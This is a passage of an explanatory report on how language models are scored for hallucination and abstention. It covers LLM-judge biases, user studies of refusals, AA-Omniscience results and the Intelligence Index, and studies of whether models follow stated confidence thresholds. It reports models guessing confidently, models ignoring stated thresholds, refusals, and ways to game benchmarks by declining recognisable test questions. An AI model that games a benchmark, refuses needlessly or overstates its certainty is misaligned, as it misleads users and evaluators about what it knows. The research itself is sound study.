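Developers often use a language model as a cheaper, faster judge, as in AlpacaEval and WildBench. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to judge the same Arena battles. The models declared far fewer ties than people did, which inflates the win rates based on their verdicts, so the table compares wins per loss.

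| Type of reply | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Technical disclaimer | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Technical refusal | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Ethical refusal | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Both models judged ethical refusals much more favorably than people did. Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" and suggests that it comes from the judges' own safety training, though the study did not test this. They did not favor technical refusals, which lowered the chance of winning by 20 points with people, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama, after adjusting for length and for how closely a reply matched the prompt. A developer who switches from human votes to these judges would reward a chatbot more for declining on policy grounds, but not for admitting that it lacks the information.

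Hedged answers also do badly with model judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test that adds hedges to answers without changing their content. GPT-4o inserted the 20 most common hedges from Zhou and colleagues' research into the answers, and people checked that the results sounded natural.

EMBER has two tasks. In the first, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decides whether the chatbot's answer is correct. In the second, the judge chooses between a right and a wrong reply to an instruction, such as converting 5 seconds to milliseconds. The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers, and how often they chose the right reply over an unhedged wrong one.

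| Judge | Accepts correct answer: plain (%) | Hedged (%) | Chooses right reply: plain (%) | Hedged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

The first task is the more troubling, because the judge is given the reference answer and only has to check for a match. GPT-4o still rejected about a quarter of the correct answers when they were hedged. Hedging led to a drop of 19 points for GPT-4's answers but only 6.6 for those of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. GPT-4o also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged, as one would expect if it treats a hedge as a sign of error.

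Nine people did the first task on 100 of the questions, and three of them graded each version. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This is good evidence that hedges don't mislead people who have a reference answer and instructions to judge correctness. Arena voters have neither, so their votes could still penalise hedging.

A further experiment compared GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, using Llama 3 70B as the judge. GPT-4o won 58.6% of comparisons when neither model hedged, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its replies. This is an extreme case, because they added the hedges regardless of whether GPT-4o was likely to be right. A judge could reasonably penalize such hedging, but a drop this large is hard to justify.

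These judges are from 2024, and larger models were generally less sensitive to hedges, so the problem may have shrunk since. But Fein and colleagues found a similar penalty in reward models near the top of a 2026 leaderboard.

### Would people leave a chatbot that abstains?

If voters dislike refusals, companies may have a commercial reason to avoid them, whatever the leaderboards reward. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, made this argument in The Conversation in September 2025, in response to OpenAI's preprint. In the essay, which Live Science reprinted as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Xing accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but objects to their effect on users. Tangermann, in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, reported Xing's prediction that people would soon give up on ChatGPT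 if it admitted ignorance even 30% of the time. Xing also objects that estimating uncertainty for every reply would take too much computation.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests the first objection most directly. The researchers showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with a reply from an AI system. None, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were either true or hallucinations that the researchers had prepared. The basic refusal was "I am unable to answer that question". Some participants saw a version that added a reason, such as not finding enough relevant information, which made the refusal very close to an abstention.

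Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. True and false answers together averaged about 1.9 points higher than refusals, and false answers scored only about 0.75 points lower than true ones. Participants were therefore much more satisfied with a hallucination than with a refusal. Adding a reason raised the score for refusals to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four.

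Nahar and colleagues stress that participants preferred hallucinations even though they rated them 0.82 points less accurate than true answers on a five-point scale. Since the overall average was 3.5 and everyone saw equal numbers of true and false answers, the hallucinations must have averaged about 3.1, near the middle of the scale. Many participants were probably unsure whether these answers were false. The result shows that people prefer a doubtful answer to none, which is a weaker finding than if they had preferred an answer they knew to be wrong.

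The same experiment gives less support to the prediction that users would leave. At the end, participants rated the whole system for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. These ratings did not differ significantly between systems that never refused and those that refused 11% or 22% of the time. The exception was participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher. They were also worse than others at telling true answers from hallucinations.

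Participants also rated the answers of the system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. They were paid to finish a session that typically took 17 minutes, and they did not choose the questions, so their patience may differ from that of someone who needs an answer.

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used chat logs from 15 models to study whether refusals make users stop chatting. Because chatbots' replies involve randomness, the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. In seven of the 13 estimates that were precise, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

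Without this matching, refusals look far more harmful for some models. The raw gap for Koala-13B, an early open chatbot, was 21 points, but it shrank to 3 after adjustment because users with risky requests tended to leave early however the model replied. The penalty for refusing also fell across three versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points for the March 2023 release to 9.8 for the January 2024 release.

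Some people end the conversation after a refusal, but that doesn't mean they stop using the product. Continuing doesn't indicate satisfaction either, since in one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users, 78% of non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. Kireyev included only prompts that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, where policy refusals are common. Arena voters penalize policy refusals more than technical ones, so the penalty for "I don't know" could be smaller.

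People may also tolerate refusals from a chatbot that is otherwise good. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, a London School of Economics study, used Arena votes to model which chatbots people choose. It found that proprietary models refused more requests than open-source ones but gave better answers and had larger market shares. These refusals, too, were mainly on policy grounds. A chatbot that abstained on 30% of Arena prompts would lose about 30 rating points at the measured rate for technical refusals, with ties counted as half a win, and it could make up that loss only by giving clearly better answers to the rest.

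The objection about computation depends on how a developer estimates uncertainty. A developer can generate several answers and check whether they agree, but ten answers take roughly ten times as much computation as one. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier needed no extra answers, though it may be less reliable for obscure facts. OpenAI's argument that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy also counts against Xing's objection, but it concerns what a model has to learn. A company could still find it expensive to check every reply.

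How much either drawback matters depends on what people use the chatbot for. Someone choosing a film for the evening loses little from a bad suggestion and may reasonably prefer a guess to "I don't know". A pharmacist checking a dose might consider a wrong answer nine times as bad as a right one is good. Under the scoring rule with L = 9, an answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 to the pharmacist, who would be better off with no answer. Paying for ten samples would also make more sense for the pharmacist. Nahar and colleagues similarly argue that systems for clinical, legal or security work may need to refuse more often even if users dislike it. Preference votes from both kinds of user count equally, so an overall ranking mostly reflects visitors' most common kinds of request.

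## AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The benchmark asks hard factual questions and scores the answers with L = 1. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the same reason for penalizing wrong answers as Kalai and colleagues do, that scoring without a penalty encourages guessing.

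### Questions, prompt and grading

The original *AA-Omniscience* set (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular source. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. The team also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough. They published 600 questions and kept the rest private so that developers could not train on them.

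Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer, and to make it clear if they don't know or need more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt doesn't include the penalty for a wrong answer, though. Under L = 1, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, but the instruction could equally mean that it should answer only when nearly certain.

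A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Partially correct answers score zero, the same as abstentions. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models they tried. The grader's instructions are not entirely consistent, since they require numbers to match to the last significant figure but include an example that accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the reference is 1.73.

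Hedged answers can be graded differently here than on SimpleQA. One example in the grading instructions is an "I don't know" reply to a question about who devised a thought experiment. The reply also suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader must mark the reply as not attempted. Such a hedge avoids the penalty for a wrong answer but earns no point. Refusals on policy grounds also count as not attempted.

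### Hallucination rate and error rate

Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy, its net score on a scale from −100 to 100 (first called the Omniscience Index) and its hallucination rate, which is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so this is not the share of questions a model gets wrong. If C is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the error rate is (1 − C)h and the net score is

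100 × (C − (1 − C)h).

The hallucination rate can mislead on its own because it covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. VentureBeat reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of every 100 questions, then, the model failed to answer 46 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 88% of those 46, or about 40.5. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the other five or six. Subtracting 40.5 from 54 gives 13.5, which is consistent with the published net score of 13, allowing for rounding.

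The two rates can also rank models differently. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and get 10 wrong, but the first gets 80 right and abstains on 10, while the second gets 20 right and abstains on 70. The first has a hallucination rate of 10/20, or 50%, and the second 10/80, or 12.5%, though users would get wrong answers equally often from either model. The hallucination rate is useful for measuring how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer.

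### Results from launch to November 2026

Only three of 36 models scored above zero at launch: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The error rates and the last two net scores in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Error rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 31 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | Just above 0 |
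| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.5 Haiku had a higher net score with fewer than half as many right answers. GPT-5 answered about half the questions wrong even though it had been told in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Scores were low partly because the team chose difficult questions.

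In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. The company removed the published questions and those that had become too easy, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version than on the first.

At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. Figures marked with a tilde are calculated from the others.

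| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Error rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | ~5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ~65 | 50 | ~17 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | ~69 | ~22 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | ~2 | 46 |

The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year, even though the questions became harder. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tied. Fable gave about ten times as many wrong answers as Argon, but made up for them with 20 more right answers per 100 questions. This ranking predates Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

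Reports of Carbon's hallucination rate conflict. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) put it at 4.2%, while *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put it at 11%. The 11% figure is right because it fits the other results. With 58% accuracy, a hallucination rate of 11% implies a net score of 53 or 54, whereas 4.2% would imply 56. The 4.2% figure may be Argon's hallucination rate or Carbon's error rate, which was between 4% and 5%. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon had both a lower hallucination rate and a lower error rate.

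Argon's hallucination rate should be treated with some caution. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% on the first version of the test. Since Argon's accuracy was 50%, it answered about 7.5% of all questions wrongly. On version 1.1 that share fell to about 2%, while GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. This may be because some of Argon's earlier "errors" were right answers to faulty questions, which the revision fixed. When a model makes so few mistakes, a few bad questions can account for much of its error rate. Wei and colleagues estimated that 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, which is more than the share of questions Argon got wrong on version 1.1.

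### The penalty in a headline ranking

Developers can ignore a specialist test more easily than a headline ranking. Kalai and colleagues objected to headline rankings after finding that nine of ten prominent benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis's own headline figure, the Intelligence Index, combines several benchmarks into a score out of 100. Version 4 of the Index added AA-Omniscience in January 2026, with 6.25% of the weight on accuracy and 6.25% on hallucination rate. Version 5, released in October, put 10% on accuracy and 5% on the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 − h.

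AA-Omniscience therefore contributes 10C + 5(1 − h) points to the Index. To see what this rewards, suppose a model answers one more of N questions instead of abstaining, and its answer is right with probability p.

If the answer is right, accuracy rises by 1/N, which adds 10/N points. But there is now one fewer response in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so h rises by about h/((1 − C)N), even though the number of wrong answers has not changed. If the answer is wrong, h rises by 1/((1 − C)N). Multiplying everything by N, the guess pays on average only if

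p × (10 − 5h/(1 − C)) > (1 − p) × 5/(1 − C).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − C)/5 and collecting the terms in p gives

p > 1/(2(1 − C) + 1 − h).

At C = 0.6 and h = 0.1, the model should answer only if it is more than 59% likely to be right, whereas under accuracy scoring it should answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

The threshold varies with a model's own results, whereas the net score's threshold is always 0.5. It is 0.33 for a model that abstains on everything, 0.50 for Argon, 0.58 for Carbon and 0.83 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Fable 5.1 it is about 1.05, higher than any probability can be. If Fable replaced an abstention with a correct answer, its Index score would fall slightly, because the smaller denominator would raise its hallucination rate and lower the score by more than the gain in accuracy would add.

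Under the equal weights of version 4, the same thing happened whenever h was greater than 1 − C, as it was for Gemini 3 Pro (0.88 against 0.46). A model always gains by replacing a wrong answer with a right one, but a scoring rule should not penalize a right answer at all. If the Index used the net score instead of the non-hallucination rate, with the same weights, a right answer would earn 15/N points and a wrong one would lose 5/N. Every model would then have the same threshold, 0.25, but it would be much more lenient.

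The penalty has already determined which model ranked first on the Index. When Carbon took the lead in late October, it had 59 points and Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. By the formula above, Carbon got about 10.3 of its points from AA-Omniscience, and Opus got about 9.0. If accuracy alone had counted for the full 15%, Carbon would have earned 8.7 and Opus 9.8. The gap would have shifted by more than two points, enough to put Opus ahead even allowing for rounding in the published scores. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page.

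Most of the other 85% of the Index still rewards guessing. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, two of the tests run agents in a computer terminal and give credit only if the finished work passes every check. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, gives a model zero if its change fails any essential check, the same score it would get for making no change. AutomationBench-AA, where agents operate business software, cancels all credit for a task if the agent breaks something it should have left alone. This discourages recklessness, but the penalty can't take the score below zero.

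HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, makes up 10% of the Index and includes 500 knowledge questions. Its prompt asks models how confident they are, but only correctness counts toward the Index. When unsure, a model therefore scores better by guessing on HLE-Diamond and abstaining on AA-Omniscience. It can distinguish the two because the AA-Omniscience prompt says that abstaining is better than being wrong. A good AA-Omniscience score thus does not guarantee that a model will abstain when users ask questions without that sentence.

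### Whether developers have responded

Google's models changed in the direction that the penalty encourages. On the same version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% and Argon had a rate of 15%. Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that Argon did worse on this test.

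By contrast, hallucination rates rose in two Anthropic models under the same scoring. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 set a new record, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to accuracy rather than few hallucinations. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, attempted more questions than Opus 5 and was the most accurate model yet at 67.2%, up from Fable 5's 65.4%, but that its hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6%.

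As a share of all questions, Fable 5.1's right and wrong answers were each about 1.8 percentage points higher than Fable 5's, so the net score stayed level. The change would raise a score based on accuracy alone and lower one that subtracts more than 1 point per wrong answer. With October's Index weights, it would lower the Index score by about 0.3 points.

Google made its change after the Index had begun to count hallucinations, which is consistent with a response to the incentive, but Google may have had other reasons. A laboratory can also do well on net score by adding knowledge while its models still guess often, as Anthropic has.

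Companies can also report errors in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The GPT-5 system card gives the percentages of right and wrong answers on SimpleQA, so readers can subtract the wrong from the right to get net scores of −4 for GPT-5-mini and −51 for o4-mini. They can also apply a different penalty for wrong answers.

### One penalty or many

With L = 1, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. That penalty would suit neither the person choosing a film nor the pharmacist checking a dose. The next table shows the scores of the four leading models from November under other penalties. The figures for L = 3 and L = 9 are approximate, because an error of half a point in the share of wrong answers shifts the last column by 4.5 points.

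| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fable is the best choice when the penalty for errors is very low, and Carbon is best at moderate penalties. Argon overtakes Carbon at a penalty of about 4 or 5. At L = 9, someone relying on either Claude model for these questions would be better off with no answers. But these scores are for replies the models had already given, and a model told that the penalty was 9 might have abstained more often.

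Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes publishing results this way as part of a scheme called triple scoring. Benchmarks would record each answer as correct, incorrect or abstained, and rank models at many confidence thresholds instead of one. In the partial-credit version, an abstention earns t. Any scoring rule that gives more points for a right answer than for an abstention, and at least as many for an abstention as for a wrong answer, can be rescaled to this version, so varying t from 0 to just below 1 covers every such rule. A model beats one that always abstains exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds t.

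Ravikumar tried this on the SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published for eight models in 2024. When t was raised from 0.5 to 0.67, OpenAI's o1-preview fell from first to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had abstained on 75% of the questions, rose from fourth to first. A model that always abstained would have beaten all eight at both thresholds. Ravikumar calls a ranking that such a model wins "decision-theoretically right and useless as a capability signal", and suggests using the range of thresholds to fix this, since it also shows the threshold at which each model stops being worth consulting.

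The proposed additions include reporting how often models abstain, separating questions that nobody could answer from those a model merely doesn't know, and measuring calibration. Ravikumar also wants abstention rates broken down by group, because a single overall score would hide differences between groups. A model might reasonably abstain more on medical questions in Swahili because it knows less Swahili, but it might also do so unreasonably, when the questions are equally difficult.

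Ravikumar's case for the scheme is weaker than the scheme itself. Ravikumar claims that leaderboards don't reward abstaining at all, and names MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K as the four benchmarks that dominate them. But version 5 of the Intelligence Index includes none of the four, and it does penalize wrong answers slightly. Ravikumar accepts that companies have already improved abstention through training, without benchmark reform, but argues that training alone cannot solve the whole problem. If training alone brought errors below 10% on a benchmark of unanswerable questions, Ravikumar would consider scoring reform helpful rather than necessary.

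Artificial Analysis has tried another way of avoiding a fixed penalty. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the Decision Score for decision models, which pick an answer and attach a probability to it. A business might act on the answer if that probability is above some threshold and otherwise pass the question to a person. If p is the stated probability, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

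50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²).

This is the average score across all thresholds. If abstaining scores t, the model answers and scores c when t is below p, and abstains and scores t when t is above p. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives pc + (1 − p²)/2, and multiplying by 100 gives the company's formula.

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 99.5, and a wrong one scores 9.5. At 60% confidence, the scores are 92 and 32. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 68 if it states 60% confidence but 63.5 if it states 90%, so it scores best by reporting its uncertainty honestly. On a test of reading business documents, the model Clef got 36% of documents entirely right and Celeris-1.1 Decision got 24%, but they had the same Decision Score because Celeris was better calibrated. The method needs a probability for every answer, which a chatbot's ordinary reply does not provide.

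### Scoring well by abstaining

A model can get a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question. In September 2026, when AA-Omniscience still used its first set of questions, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so it could probably answer few of the questions correctly and declined most of them. Ranking by hallucination rate alone would have put it above GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest net score.

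The net score is harder to exploit, but a model that always abstained would score zero, which would have ranked fourth of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reducing the penalty for wrong answers to 0.5. They also note that no model came close to always abstaining, since the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. By November 2026 the leading models had net scores far above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked well below them.

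On the Intelligence Index, a model that abstains on every AA-Omniscience question still gets the full 5 points for non-hallucination. GPT-5's launch results would get slightly less, about 4.9 points for accuracy and non-hallucination combined. Abstaining across the whole Index would fail, because the model would score almost nothing on the other benchmarks. But a developer could gain by training a model to recognise AA-Omniscience-style questions and decline them more often.

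The same problem has appeared in the company's tests of decision models. One test, AA-Symmetry, checks whether a model gives the same answer when the wording or the order of the options changes. Models from Baseten ranked first because they consistently chose "I don't know". Mammoth 27B picked the same answer 99% of the time, which is consistent but not necessarily useful.

### What short questions leave out

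AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts that fit in a few words. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues warn that questions written by GPT-5 may favor models from the same family. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital that chose by overall score would not have picked the best model for health questions.

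The ban on tools also matters, because many chatbots can look up facts they don't know. Artificial Analysis argues that models need their own knowledge to search well. Its example is a model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation MCP and searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol". That is a good reason to measure recall, but a model that guesses without tools might check its answer when it has them.

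In longer work, a single reply can contain dozens of claims, and one grade for the whole reply cannot score each one separately. The company's version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, gives no credit for a document containing a significant hallucination, however good the rest is. The lowest score is zero, so an agent that submits such a document scores the same as one that submits nothing. This test is not part of the Intelligence Index.

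## The proposal to state the error penalty in the question

AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for every wrong answer, but its prompt doesn't state the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the questions of benchmarks already in use. A model can then use the stated penalty to decide when to guess, as a student does in an exam with printed marking rules.

### Confidence targets and open rubrics

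The 2025 preprint from OpenAI calls these rules confidence targets. Its sample instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scoring as 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The preprint lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. At t = 0 the instruction is to make a best guess, as in an ordinary exam.

The *Nature* version calls a rubric open if the question includes the scoring rule and closed if it doesn't. Its experiments use the scoring variant that gives partial credit for abstaining. At t = 0.75, the text added to the question begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and then says that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. At t = 0, the added text says never to abstain.

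Stating the penalty in the question allows objective grading even if the number is arbitrary. Developers would struggle to agree on an ideal penalty, because it would match the harm a wrong answer does, which varies with the question, the application and the user. Stating the penalty could also settle which model is best. With a hidden penalty, cautious models replace bold ones at the top as the penalty rises, as the AA-Omniscience scores showed. A model that adjusts to each stated penalty could come first at all of them. GPT-5-mini is a small example of such adjustment. It abstained often on plain SimpleQA questions but overtook o4-mini in accuracy once the question told it to guess.

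Kalai's team wants these rules in the main benchmarks because special hallucination tests rarely reach the leaderboards. OpenAI's preprint contrasts the problem with chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with a single test, because dropping the word hardly affects any other score. But abstaining more often lowers a model's score on most benchmarks, which easily outweighs the gain on one extra test that rewards it. OpenAI's blog post likewise warns that models will keep learning to guess if "the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses". The preprint would add the rules to benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where a programming agent could then submit a fix or decline, knowing the penalty for a broken fix.

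### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer who follows the scores would adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. (*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to their code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) With the technique, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. The final reply is the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't.

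The table gives the average score per question, first without the technique and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
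| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The technique lowered every model's score under a closed rubric with accuracy scoring, but raised every score under an open rubric, including at L = 3 and L = 9.

The result at L = 0 came from a different technique. The rule there was never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore shows only that a second attempt helps accuracy. Accuracy scoring still gives models no reason to abstain, even when the question states the scoring rule.

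At L = 1, the technique helped even when the question didn't mention the penalty. The closed-rubric scores imply that with it Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it raises Gemini's score whenever a wrong answer loses more than roughly half a point. For the other three models, the break-even penalty is between about 0.2 and 0.4 points. A developer could create an incentive to use the technique by subtracting points for wrong answers without telling the model.

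Stating the rule in the question helped even without the technique. At L = 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models also abstained more at higher thresholds.

They still did not abstain enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, every model scored below zero without the technique, so it would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although it was supposed to answer only when its chance of being right was above 75%. The models may have overestimated their chances or ignored the threshold. The scores alone don't show which.

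### Do models follow the stated threshold?

A model might abstain more under an open rubric simply because the question mentions abstaining, regardless of the number stated. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried to separate the effect of the mention from the effect of the number. The main experiments used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

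Moon used the wording from *Nature*, with and without an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never make a model abstain less. Other changes in wording also had a larger effect than the threshold. At t = 0.75, abstention was 9% when Moon added a request for a short reply and 24% when Moon stated the rule as point penalties. It was 55% when Moon dropped the threshold and just told the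 model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know.

An average can hide what happens on individual questions, so Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question at five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.99. A model that thinks its answer is 80% likely to be right should answer at 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Whatever its estimate, a model that abstains at one threshold should also abstain at every higher one. If it abstains at 0.75 and answers at 0.9, no single estimate can explain both decisions.

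Without the extra "I abstain" line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst checkpoint broke it on 40.1%. The test is useful because it can be run without knowing the right answer or the model's actual confidence. It assumes that the stated threshold doesn't change the model's estimate, which Moon could not verify. Passing also proves little, because a model that abstains on every question passes. With the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints were nearly consistent, but they abstained almost always.

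Moon then showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model told 80% should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The average rose to 0.182 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. Poor estimates of their own accuracy are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although some models' decisions depended on their own assessment of the answer as well as the stated probability.

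These small models had learned few of the answers, and were right on 35% to 61% of questions when they had to guess. Moon also tested eight other models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt included the "I abstain" line, their abstention rate rose by at most 4.8 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability (0.46 and 0.31), but hardly at all when they had to decide on their own whether to answer.

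The frontier models tested in *Nature* did abstain more as the threshold rose, so Moon's results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. The results still show that a high abstention rate alone doesn't establish that a model is following the rule. Moon recommends also reporting whether the model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it answers.

### Penalties and rewards in larger models

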